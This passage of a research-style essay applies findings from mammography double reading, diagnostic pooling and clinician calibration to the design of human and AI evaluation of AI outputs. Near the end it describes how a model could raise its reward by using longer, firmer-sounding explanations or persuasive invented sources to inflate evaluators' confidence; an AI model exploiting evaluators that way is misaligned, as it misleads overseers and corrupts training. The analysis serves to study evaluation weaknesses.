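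The radiology trials give some reason for caution, because a spoken checklist also directed readers' attention from item to item and the reluctance remained. Claim-by-claim rating differs by requiring an explicit answer each time, which may or may not be enough to overcome that reluctance. It can also hide faults that depend on how the steps fit together. Step 14 is dangerous only because no earlier step checks the copy, and an evaluator who sees it alone might reasonably mark it as correct. Evaluators would still need to read the whole guide, preferably before they start rating the separate steps.

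## What a second evaluator catches

A developer can ask two people to check the same output instead of changing how one evaluator works. Radiologists call this *double reading*. Two readers examine each case, and a rule settles their disagreements. Many European breast-screening programmes do this with every mammogram, so researchers can measure what the second reader adds, which is less than the first reader's record would suggest.

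### The second reader in a Dutch programme

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 mammograms from the south of the Netherlands. Two radiologists from a team of 13 read each one, and neither saw the other's verdict. If either found something suspicious, the screening programme recalled the woman for more tests.

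After about two years of follow-up, 866 of the women were known to have breast cancer. The first reader had recalled 616 of them, or 71%. A second reader with the same detection rate and independent errors would have caught 71% of the other 250, or about 178, but the actual second reader caught 82.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. Of the 250 cancers, 162 were found between screenings, and some of those had probably grown since the mammogram or weren't visible on it. If only 40 of the 162 had been visible, the first reader's detection rate would have been 83%, and a second reader with independent errors would have found about 106 more cancers. If only six had been visible, the expected number would be 82, which is how many the second reader found. Coolen and colleagues also don't report how many cancers the second reader recalled in total, so the assumption of equal detection rates is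 a guess.

At least some such cancers are visible. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) covers an earlier period of Dutch screening in which radiographers, the staff who take the images, also gave an opinion. At screening, the radiographers marked 20 cancers that the radiologists did not flag and that were found before the next screening.

The second reader found 82 more cancers but also raised 530 more false alarms, increasing cancers found by 13% and false alarms by 23%. That is 6.5 false alarms for each additional cancer, compared with 3.8 for each cancer the first reader found. Most of the women whom only the second reader recalled needed further imaging but no biopsy. The extra cancers tended to be less aggressive, and some might never have harmed the patient.

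### Errors that both readers make

A much larger English study, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), lets us repeat the calculation with the second reader's own detection rate. It analysed the records of 1,119,191 women from 43 screening centres. For 382,490 of them, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second reader. Within three years, 4,123 of these women had a known cancer. The following figures come from combining the published counts.

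| | Cancers | Share the second reader found |
|---|---|---|
| First reader found it | 3,066 | 96% |
| First reader missed it | 1,057 | 27% |
| All known cancers | 4,123 | 78% |

If the readers' errors had been independent, the second reader would have found about 78% of the cancers in each group. Part of the difference again comes from cancers that nobody could have seen. The 27% is also slightly too low, because the counts leave out any cancer missed when a third opinion overruled the second reader.

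False alarms give a cleaner test because they don't depend on how many missed cancers were visible. The first reader recalled 16,390 women in whom the centres found no cancer. The second reader recalled 3.9% of all women without a detected cancer. If the two readers' errors were independent, the second reader would have recalled about 640 of those 16,390 women, but they recalled about 9,000. The correlation between the two readers' false alarms is roughly 0.56, so the pair is worth about 1.3 independent readers by the earlier formula for the effective number of evaluators.

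Many of these false alarms were reasonable decisions. A harmless lump can look just like a cancer, and a careful reader should then ask for more tests. A second careful reader asks for them too, for the same reason. Two evaluators may similarly both flag a correct program because it uses an unusual technique, or a true claim because it sounds implausible.

### Rules for settling disagreements

The value of a second reader also depends on what happens when the two disagree. In the Dutch programme that Coolen and colleagues studied, one reader's suspicion was enough for a recall. English centres use *arbitration*, in which a third reader or a small group decides. Under *consensus*, the two readers discuss the case and try to agree.

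Suppose each evaluator catches 70% of faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound outputs. The table compares two situations. In the first, all errors are independent. In the second, every evaluator misses the same fifth of the faults and independently catches 87.5% of the rest. False alarms are independent in both.

| Rule | Faults caught, errors independent | Faults caught, a fifth invisible to all | False alarms |
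|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| Report if either objects | 91% | 79% | 9.8% |
| Report only if both object | 49% | 61% | 0.3% |
| Third evaluator settles disagreements | 78% | 77% | 0.7% |

Reporting a fault whenever either evaluator objects catches the most faults but nearly doubles the false alarms. Arbitration misses some of those faults but removes most of the false alarms, though it would remove fewer if both evaluators raised the same ones, as the English readers did. No rule can catch a fault that neither evaluator reported, because the arbiter reviews only what they report.

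A similar trade-off appears in real screening. Cooper and colleagues summarise Dutch research by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, who compared the two main rules with and without the second reader seeing the first reader's verdict.

| | Recall if either reader objects | Third reader settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| First verdict hidden | 83.1% of cancers found, 3.3% of women recalled | 76% found, 2.2% recalled |
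| First verdict visible | 75.5% found, 2.9% recalled | 72.7% found, 2.3% recalled |

When the first verdict was hidden, arbitration cut recalls by a third but lowered detection by about 7 percentage points. These figures come from a retrospective exercise, so no patient's care depended on the third readers' answers.

Discussing disagreements made little difference in Duijm and colleagues' study of 106,093 mammograms. It led to 1,448 referrals, compared with 1,473 if every suspicion had led to referral, and the share of cancers found was almost the same (68.6% and 68.8%). The second readers tried not to look at the first verdict before deciding, but they could see it, so some disagreements may have disappeared before anyone discussed them.

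For AI evaluation, the choice of rule should depend on how much time and effort it takes to check a suspicion. If a quick test can show whether a reported bug is real, it makes sense to act on every objection. If each objection delays a release by a week, arbitration looks better. When the judgements are comparisons for a reward model, the developer may not need to settle disagreements, since the model can learn from one vote for each answer.

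### Seeing the first verdict

The English centres differed in whether the second reader could see the first reader's decision, and Cooper and colleagues used this difference to estimate how much seeing it sways the second reader. Their figures are for women attending their first screening and are adjusted for the women's age and for differences between readers and centres.

| | First verdict hidden | First verdict visible |
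|---|---|---|
| Second reader recalls after a recall | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Second reader recalls after a negative verdict | 2.33% | 2.32% |

Seeing a recall made the second reader more likely to recall the woman too, while seeing a negative verdict had no such effect. This may be because first readers pass about 95% of women, so the second reader expects a negative verdict anyway.

Extra agreement matters in England because a case on which both readers agree usually skips arbitration by a third reader. If the second reader copies a mistaken recall, the third reader usually has no chance to correct it. Consistent with this, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer when the first verdict was hidden and 20.6% when it was visible. Cancer detection didn't clearly differ (0.88% of women screened when the verdict was hidden and 0.86% when it was visible).

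The centres chose whether to hide the first reader's verdict, however, and those that hid it may have had better readers. First readers at those centres also recalled slightly fewer women, even though a first reader has no earlier verdict to see. The six centres that used both methods still had a lower recall rate when the verdict was hidden, which makes better readers a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

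In Klompenhouwer and colleagues' Dutch research, letting the second reader see the first reader's verdict was associated with fewer recalls and fewer cancers found, whereas in England it was associated with more recalls. The Dutch programme recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed, so a second reader who deferred to a negative verdict could cause a cancer to be missed. Developers therefore can't assume that seeing an earlier verdict will always lead evaluators to report more, or always to report less.

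How much a second evaluator defers also seems to depend on who gave the first verdict. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 Scottish screenings in which second readers could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. The records don't show which second readers looked at the first opinion, and they may have agreed more with experienced readers because those readers are more often right.

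Similar evidence exists for AI judges, though not for people who evaluate AI. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight language models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one version, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a low earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random. Seven of the eight then gave lower average scores, by up to 0.7 points.

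Wrong labels had a similar effect in a test on messages that people had already classified. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that an earlier system had mislabelled, and corrected 21.6% of them when the old label was left out and 11.3% when it was included. When given a wrong label for other messages that it had labelled correctly on its own, it switched to the wrong label in 10% of cases. A warning to ignore the earlier judgement prevented the loss of accuracy on the messages but didn't help in a separate test with numerical scores, so leaving the earlier judgement out is more dependable.

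The same fix is available for human evaluators and takes almost no extra effort. Each can record a verdict before seeing anyone else's, and the developer can keep that verdict even if the evaluator later changes their mind. New evaluators can still learn from an experienced colleague's reasons afterwards.

### Reading in a different order

Two readers might also miss the same cases because both reach them when they are tired. If one reads a batch forwards and the other backwards, they should be tired on different cases, so each can catch some of what the other misses. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this idea in the CO-OPS trial, which supplied the data for Cooper and colleagues' later analysis. Software randomly assigned 37,688 batches of mammograms, from 1,194,147 women, to be read by both readers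 in the same order or in opposite orders.

Having the two readers review cases in opposite orders made no detectable difference. They found cancer in 0.88% of women, compared with 0.87% when both used the same order, and they disagreed about equally often (3.43% and 3.48%). The result was the same at centres that hid the first reader's verdict from the second.

The likely reason is that fatigue wasn't causing the misses. Over 40 mammograms, a single reader's recall rate fell from 6.4% to 4.6% with no measurable change in the rate at which they found cancers, so they were raising fewer false alarms. A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so a different order may still help evaluators who tire while reviewing code all afternoon. But it won't help when two readers miss a tumour because it is faint.

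### Pooling independent diagnoses

Gains are larger when doctors name a disease instead of answering yes or no. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from an online platform. Doctors and medical students, working alone, had each submitted a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The researchers combined the lists of randomly chosen people, giving a diagnosis one point each time it was ranked first, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on.

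Individuals had the right answer among their top three diagnoses in 62.5% of cases. Pooling two people's lists raised this to about 75%, and pooling nine raised it to 85.6%. Only the top three diagnoses on the pooled list counted, so the gain didn't come from longer lists. When each person and each group could give only one diagnosis, groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points.

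Groups without a relevant specialist also did better than individual specialists. On 166 cases in the specialists' own fields, the specialists were right 66.3% of the time, and pairs of doctors from other fields were right 77.7% of the time. But individual doctors from other fields scored 63.9%, so these cases can't have demanded much specialist knowledge. Most participants were trainees or students, and nobody has shown that the gains carry over to real patients.

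Pooling may work so well here because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose nine people each have a 40% chance of naming the right disease, and their errors spread evenly over six other diseases. The right answer then gets more votes than any other about 67% of the time. If there were only one possible wrong answer, a majority of the nine would be right only 27% of the time.

This suggests asking AI evaluators to say what is wrong with an output and where. Two people who independently object to the same line of code provide better evidence than two who each click "faulty". Someone then has to decide which descriptions match. Barnett and colleagues' reviewers did this by hand and didn't always agree (kappa 0.70). *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* describes an automated version that first translates each diagnosis into a standard medical vocabulary.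 No such vocabulary exists for the faults of AI systems, but a developer could build a small one for a single kind of task.

### When pooling fails

A group can do worse than its best member. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* describes research by Ralf Kurvers and colleagues, who pooled more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer. Groups outperformed their best doctor only when the members were about equally accurate. If three evaluators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 90% of the time. If one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the vote is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to rely on the best evaluator alone.

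To do that, the developer has to know which evaluator is best. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy*, a study of spine images, measured the readers on 70% of the images and tested the groups on the rest. Developers could use items with known answers to measure AI evaluators in the same way.

Adding evaluators helps less when most of them miss the same things. In *Enhancing mitosis quantification and detection in meningiomas with computational digital pathology*, pathologists looked for dividing cells in images of brain tumours. On average, 75% of the cells that an individual reported were really dividing, and groups of three raised this to 90%. But an individual found 67% of the dividing cells, groups of three found 70%, and groups of 37 found only 72%, less than the two best individuals (76%). Pooling removed many false alarms because few pathologists made the same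 one, but like the majority votes on rare blood cells described earlier, it helped little with targets that most people overlook.

Developers can flag a fault even if only a minority of evaluators object. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) tested majority voting and also a *quorum*, under which a patient is recalled if a set number of radiologists object. Radiologists found more cancers under every rule tested than they did alone. With a low quorum, such as two objections out of nine, developers can catch a fault that most evaluators miss.

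### Choosing the second evaluator

A less accurate second evaluator may be more useful than a more accurate one if they catch more of the faults the first evaluator misses. Suppose the first evaluator catches 70 of 100 known faults. One candidate for second evaluator also catches 70, but only 10 of those are new. Another catches 50, of which 25 are new. If the developer acts on every objection, the second candidate is more useful, provided their false alarms are tolerable. The same candidate might do harm if a third person is added and decisions are made by majority vote.

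Duijm and colleagues' study offers some support for mixing backgrounds. A single radiologist found 63.9% of cancers. Adding a second radiologist raised this to 68.6%, while adding a pair of radiographers raised it to 75.2%. But the programme would have had to refer many more women, 1.96% of those screened instead of 1.36%. There were also two radiographers, and this comparison counted every suspicion they raised, so they may have found more cancers because they noticed different things or just because they were readier to object.

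Individual skill mattered too. The eight radiologists' detection rates ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%, and two breast imaging specialists made 25 of the 37 discoveries that the first reader had missed. A programmer and a clinician might together catch more faults in AI-written code that handles medical records than two programmers would. A developer could test this prediction by counting how many of one evaluator's misses each possible partner catches.

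Second opinions are probably more useful in audits than in training data. Independent mistakes tend to average out in training even without a second opinion, so the money could instead pay for a judgement on a new pair of answers. In an audit, one missed fault may reach users, and there is no later comparison to offset it.

Knowing about the second evaluator could also make the first one less careful. Coolen and colleagues point out that their readers might have read differently without a colleague to catch what they missed. A developer could check for this by telling evaluators that some outputs, chosen at random, will have only one reviewer.

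### Agreement is not accuracy

Developers often treat agreement between evaluators as a sign of good data. In the Dutch programme, both radiologists agreed that nothing looked suspicious on the mammograms of 168 women who turned out to have cancer. They disagreed about the 82 cancers that only the second radiologist found.

De Vries and colleagues compared pairs of Scottish readers, whose agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.96. Pairs that agreed more sent fewer cases to the third reader but did not find more cancers. The study may have missed a link between agreement and accuracy, because its estimates for pairs who had read few mammograms together were very imprecise and it didn't count cancers that came to light between screenings. Still, a manager who rewarded agreement could save money on arbitration without improving anyone's accuracy.

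A developer who looks for errors among the disagreements should also check a random sample of outputs that everyone approved.

### When experts disagree on principle

In the cases so far, one reader was right and the other wrong, even if it took two years to find out which. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where this may not be true. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. They used five-point scales for eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm, after a 90-minute session on using the scales consistently.

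The raters agreed very little. Their intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the responses rather than between the raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The raters disagreed more on responses about suicide than on those about attention disorders, by about 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

The lowest figure was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly the response acknowledged the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, and said in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for the response to suggest professional help and not pretend to be therapy. They disagreed about what a good response should contain, not because either had overlooked something, and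 the average of their scores represents neither view.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that experts' disagreement here is principled and that better measurement can't remove it. The interviews support this well for boundaries, but the statistics are weaker evidence. This version of the intraclass correlation falls when one rater is consistently stricter than another, even if both rank the responses identically. Such strictness wouldn't affect which of two answers wins a comparison. The paper also describes 5 as the best score on every scale but later treats high scores on the harm scales as signs of greater harm, so it is unclear whether the strictest psychiatrist thought the responses were more dangerous or less. The study had only three raters, so it shows that such disagreement can occur but not how common it is.

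Each psychiatrist also rated each response only once. A developer who wants to separate errors from principled disagreements could ask evaluators to rate some outputs again a few weeks later. People who contradict their own earlier ratings are making independent errors. If two evaluators are each consistent but disagree with each other, the developer can show each of them what the other noticed. An evaluator who had overlooked a wrong phone number for a crisis line will probably change their rating, but one who knew that the response contained no reminder about AI, and thinks it didn't need one, probably won't.

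Arbitration works for the telephone number because the third person can check a fact. On the reminder, an arbiter would only add a third opinion, and Jafari and colleagues warn that pressing experts to agree can produce a false consensus. They suggest that evaluators state their approach before they start and that developers disclose whose approach shaped the system. The developer still has to decide whether the model should give the reminder, and adding evaluators can't settle that policy choice. Once the decision is in the written instructions, an evaluator who ignores it is making an error.

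## Confidence that does not track accuracy

When two evaluators disagree, a developer might side with the more confident one. AISI asks in its research agenda whether more confident evaluators should be given more weight. They should if people are more confident when they are right, but doctors are often about as confident in their wrong diagnoses as in their right ones.

### Overconfidence and uninformative confidence

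*Calibration* is how closely a person's stated confidence matches their accuracy. To measure it, researchers group the person's judgements by stated confidence and calculate the proportion correct in each group. A well-calibrated person is right on 90% of the judgements they make with 90% confidence. In the invented example below, two evaluators each make 200 judgements, half with 90% confidence and half with 70%.

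| Stated confidence | Evaluator A correct | Evaluator B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 80% |
| 70% | 55% | 80% |
| Average: 80% | 65% | 80% |

Evaluator A is overconfident by 15 percentage points at every confidence level, but is right more often when more confident. Evaluator B's average confidence matches their accuracy, but B is just as confident when wrong as when right. If the developer can recheck only the less confident half of each evaluator's judgements, that half will contain 45 of A's 70 errors (64%) but only 20 of B's 40, as many as a random half would be expected to contain.

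Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use a separate measure for each problem. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (judgements in group / all judgements) × |confidence − proportion correct|

It is 15 points for A and 10 for B. The other measure, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right judgement came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The maximum is 1, and confidence that carries no information scores 0.5. A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.5.

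A person can be badly overconfident and still be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who is 100% confident whenever they are right and 99% confident whenever they are wrong. This person is very overconfident, but anyone could identify all their errors from their confidence ratings. If an evaluator's confidence were consistently 15 points too high, a developer could discover this using items with known answers and subtract 15 points, much as Epping and colleagues recalibrated crowd labels. No formula could correct the ratings of an evaluator who is equally confident in right and wrong judgements, because those ratings contain no information about which judgements to doubt.

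### Doctors' confidence on easy and hard cases

In a 2013 experiment, Ashley Meyer, Hardeep Singh and colleagues tested whether doctors' confidence tracks their accuracy. They discuss it in *Bold and Wrong*, a podcast from CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals. The researchers gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. Each case came in four stages, from the patient's history to a definitive test. After each stage, the doctors listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

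The doctors correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. A rating of 6.4 may not mean exactly 64%, but the doctors were almost as confident about the cases they nearly always got wrong as they were about the easier ones.

Before the definitive test, the doctors could ask for other tests, second opinions, referrals or reference materials. The more confident they were, the fewer tests they requested. They asked for reference materials more often on the harder cases, so they had some sense of the difficulty. But Singh told CRICO that, on the whole, doctors did not seek help when they most needed it. The study had only two hard cases, so the size of the gap may depend on which cases the researchers chose.

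Other studies have found that confidence tracks accuracy, though often only weakly. In *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy*, rheumatologists put their chance of being right at 61% on average when the right diagnosis was among their top three, and at 55% when it wasn't.

Ali, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, found a clearer link between confidence and accuracy. They showed 252 people seven cases, each with a photograph and five possible diagnoses. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 27% with each extra point of confidence on a ten-point scale. However, the averages for each case show that the link failed in some cases.

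| Case | Average confidence (1–10) | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hairy tongue | 7.2 | 70% |
| Pyogenic granuloma (a benign growth) | 7.0 | 63% |
| Lichen planus (an inflammatory disease) | 6.9 | 55% |
| Mouth cancer | 6.7 | 63% |
| Leukoplakia (white patches) | 6.6 | 60% |
| Facial nerve palsy | 6.3 | 35% |
| Shingles | 6.1 | 54% |

Participants were slightly more confident about facial palsy than about shingles, but were right about it much less often. In facial palsy, the healthy side pulls the mouth towards itself, so the healthy side can look like the affected one. Some participants recognised the palsy but chose the wrong side. Unlike a faint sign, which leaves people unsure, a misleading sign can make them confident in a wrong answer, and an invented citation could do the same to an evaluator.

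Partial knowledge may also produce misplaced confidence. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports that clinicians were confident in both right and wrong answers to statistical questions. On questions about vaccine efficacy and p-values, most of the overconfidence came from people with middling scores. If evaluators are similar, a developer should check for misplaced confidence among people who know a little about a subject as well as among complete outsiders.

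### Why experience may not correct it

Experienced doctors tend to be more confident, but not always much more accurate. Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, collected 2,445 assessments of facial skin lesions from 157 dermatologists and trainees. Those with less than a year's experience of using a dermatoscope, a magnifying device for examining skin, felt confident in 28% of their assessments, compared with 64.5% for those with more than eight years' experience. But the less experienced group identified the lesion correctly 47.7% of the time, and the more experienced group 49.1%.

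The experts' confidence still carried some information. When the task was only to separate melanoma from everything else, confident assessments were right 78.1% of the time and unconfident ones 61.4%. Confident assessments were about equally accurate at every level of experience. However, about 58% of the lesions in the collection weren't melanomas, so someone who always answered "not melanoma" would have been right almost as often as the dermatologists were when they were unconfident.

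People learn from experience how often they are wrong only if they find out about their mistakes. Meyer told CRICO that doctors sometimes see a patient with a difficult problem and never hear what happened afterward. She contrasted them with weather forecasters, who get constant feedback and can adjust their confidence. A doctor who hears nothing may also take that as a sign of success.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 on two conditions for trusting it. The field must contain regular patterns that a person could learn, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also warned against treating an expert's confidence as evidence that the intuition is sound.

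Evaluators of AI outputs may lack both useful feedback and stable cues. Someone who approves a legal answer will rarely hear whether it was right, because the user who later discovers a mistake has no way to reach them. If the developer tells evaluators only how often they agree with colleagues, they may learn to predict their colleagues' opinions rather than which answers are correct. Training also changes the model, so the signs of a fault that evaluators learned last year may no longer be reliable. Evaluators who check code against good tests get better feedback, since they can find out within seconds that a program fails.

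Learning more about a case does not replace learning its outcome. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes a study by Oskamp in which clinicians learned about one patient in stages. Their confidence rose substantially with each stage, but their accuracy improved only modestly. In *Calibrating how doctors think and seek information to minimise errors in diagnosis*, Meyer and Singh (2016) say that doctors in their own experiment tended to stay overconfident and keep their diagnoses even as test results came in. Evaluators might likewise become more confident in a verdict as they read more of an agent's log, without becoming much more accurate.

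### Feedback for medical interns

*Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) tested whether feedback improves calibration. The study randomly assigned 125 Dutch medical interns to three groups, and 116 finished. Each intern diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five possible answers and rating their confidence. One group got no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and the third saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognise it. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

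| On the ten new X-rays | No feedback | Right or wrong | Correct answer explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Average confidence (0–10) | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| R², all cases | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| R², easy cases | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| R², difficult cases | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The researchers measured calibration with R², the share of the variation in accuracy between interns that their confidence accounts for. Feedback with explanations raised R² from 0.06 to 0.22 on easy cases, equivalent to raising the correlation from about 0.24 to 0.47. It made no difference on difficult cases. These analyses were exploratory, and only two of the ten test X-rays were difficult. An intern could therefore score only 0%, 50% or 100% on the difficult cases, which makes a relationship with confidence hard to detect.

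R² is also a limited measure of calibration. It shows whether the more confident interns were the more accurate ones, but it would be just as high if every intern were 30 points more confident. It also does not show whether individual interns knew which X-rays to doubt.

The averages suggest that feedback mainly taught interns to read X-rays. The researchers multiplied the confidence ratings by ten to compare them with accuracy. On that scale, the group without feedback was overconfident by about 8 points, and the group with explanations was underconfident by about 4. The difference arose because accuracy was 19 points higher with explanations, while confidence was only about 6 or 7 points higher. The higher accuracy is good for patients, but it gives little reason to expect interns to recognise their remaining errors.

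The trial supports explaining the answers to known-answer items to AI evaluators instead of only marking their responses right or wrong, although the difference between the two kinds of feedback was small. A developer should also measure calibration separately on hard items, because evaluators could learn to be sensibly confident about obvious bugs while still misjudging subtle ones.

Meyer and Singh suggest giving doctors feedback on how they worked, such as what information they failed to collect, as well as on whether they were right. But they don't know whether lessons from one case carry over to others, and they warn that feedback could make doctors order too many tests. They also report that doctors in academic settings were better calibrated than other doctors. Meyer and Singh speculate that teaching and faster feedback from specialists might explain this.

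*Calibrate Dx*, a resource from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, guides clinicians through a review of their own diagnostic performance. AI evaluators could similarly review a sample of answers they had approved, once someone has established which were right. They would need to record their confidence when they first judge each answer, because people who know the outcome may misremember how sure they were.

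### How well calibrated are people who judge AI outputs?

Many studies from 2025 and 2026 record confidence or accuracy, but few record both in a way that lets us compare them. Most involve members of the public rather than professional evaluators.

For their main test of ordinary AI explanations, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) had 122 people each read answers to 40 questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. People were overconfident in the answers to multiple-choice questions. Part of this may be due to the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only about half of them right, so someone who expected a normal mix would have been too trusting.

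People's estimates of the chance that an answer was right had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. The choice of questions doesn't explain this, because the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions. The explanations did not convey that information. AUC here measures how well the estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, not whether people knew which of their own verdicts to doubt, since someone who gives an answer a 5% chance of being right is very confident that it is wrong.

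In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. People trusted an answer more when the text expressed certainty and when the explanation was longer. The extra length did not help them judge the answer, since the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of certainty.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 and measured their confidence in their verdicts. People judged the claims after either talking to one AI adviser, which argued for the wrong side half the time, or watching two AI systems argue opposite sides. The researchers scored confidence with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and someone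 who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after talking to one adviser (lower is better). With one adviser, their confidence was less useful than a constant 50%. However, some judges gave their own verdict on a true-or-false question less than a 50% chance of being right, which makes no sense as a probability, so they may have used the scale loosely. Among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 who were wrong both before and after, confidence in their answers rose 20.0% with one adviser and 9.9% with a debate.

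*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found that people who checked an AI system's answers online became more confident in those answers, even when they were wrong. This resembles Oskamp's result, in which clinicians' confidence grew faster than their accuracy. The participants knew the system was usually right but sometimes wrong, so they may have looked for confirmation or given too much weight to evidence that agreed with the answer.

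In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their own decisions also hardly depended on whether an AI system's advice was right. On a seven-point scale, it averaged about 5.8 after correct advice and 5.7 after incorrect advice. The AI system's certainty made a slightly larger difference, with people's confidence averaging about 5.9 when certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. But people can reject bad advice, so a confident decision after incorrect advice isn't necessarily a mistake.

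*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found some evidence that confidence does track accuracy. People tended to be less confident about some of the fallacies that fooled them most, such as hasty generalisations, and more confident about others that they rated as less logical, such as slippery-slope arguments. Giving less weight to hesitant ratings would have helped a developer in this case, though the pattern rests on a comparison of a few types of fallacy.

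Other recent studies recorded evaluators' confidence without focusing on whether it matched their accuracy. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) recorded software students' confidence in their assessments of 962 AI outputs, 82% of which they called perfect. They were less confident than usual when they thought an output had minor flaws. But this analysis compared the students' confidence with their own verdicts, so it can't show how many of the "perfect" outputs had faults. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) knew which AI answers were right and asked people how confident they were, but the main results concern people's verdicts rather than their confidence.

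### Weighting ratings by confidence

Suppose two evaluators compare a correct answer with a wrong one. One prefers the correct answer with 90% confidence, and the other prefers the wrong answer with 60% confidence. If their votes count equally, they cancel out. To weight the votes by confidence, we can convert each vote into odds in favour of the correct answer and multiply them. Odds of 9 to 1 times odds of 2 to 3 are 6 to 1, or an 86% chance that the correct answer is better. This calculation is right if both evaluators are well calibrated, they rely on separate evidence, and the two answers were equally likely to be better at the start.

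Now suppose the wrong answer cites a convincing but invented source. One evaluator believes it and prefers the wrong answer with 90% confidence. The other notices a gap in the argument but is only 60% sure it matters. The same calculation gives odds of 6 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer.

| | Prefers correct answer | Prefers wrong answer | Equal votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence is informative | 90% sure | 60% sure | Tie | 86% for the correct answer |
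| Wrong answer is persuasive | 60% sure | 90% sure | Tie | 86% for the wrong answer |

A tied vote doesn't train a reward model to score either answer higher. If the model learned from the weighted vote in the persuasive case, it would score the wrong answer higher by ln 6, or about 1.8 points. By the reweighting formula used earlier, training at λ = 1 would then multiply the wrong answer's probability relative to the correct one's by six.

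Weighting by confidence can therefore work well on one set of outputs and badly on another. Suppose the more confident evaluator is right in 86% of ordinary disagreements but in only 20% of those involving a persuasive wrong answer. If one disagreement in ten involves a persuasive wrong answer, siding with the more confident evaluator gives the right result 79% of the time. If six in ten do, the figure falls to 46%, which is worse than chance. A developer could test weighting on an early model, find that it helps, and then train a later model for which it makes the results worse.

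Weighting votes by confidence also lets a model raise its score by making evaluators surer of a preference they already hold, which would gain it nothing if votes counted equally. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that longer explanations and firmer wording might be enough to do this. A model controls both, and they affected people's confidence on average, so this error could meet the conditions for an exploitable one.

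The best result in favour of using confidence comes from AI annotators. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), researchers trained a larger model on a small model's choices between pairs of responses. When they kept only the 30% of choices about which the small model was most confident, the larger model scored 71.3 on a measure based on a reference reward model, compared with 63.2 using all the choices and 61.8 using human labels. But a model's confidence is computed the same way each time, and it is unclear whether discarding hesitant human judgements would help as much.

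People also differ in how confident they generally are. In Ali and colleagues' study, those who were confident about one case tended to be confident about the others, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.73. Some of this may reflect skill, since the group included both dentists and students. If the rest is temperament, weighting ratings by raw confidence gives confident people more influence whether or not they are more accurate. A developer could compare each confidence rating with that person's usual confidence, as *Beyond Correctness* did with its students, or ignore stated confidence and weight people by their accuracy on items on the same subject with known answers.

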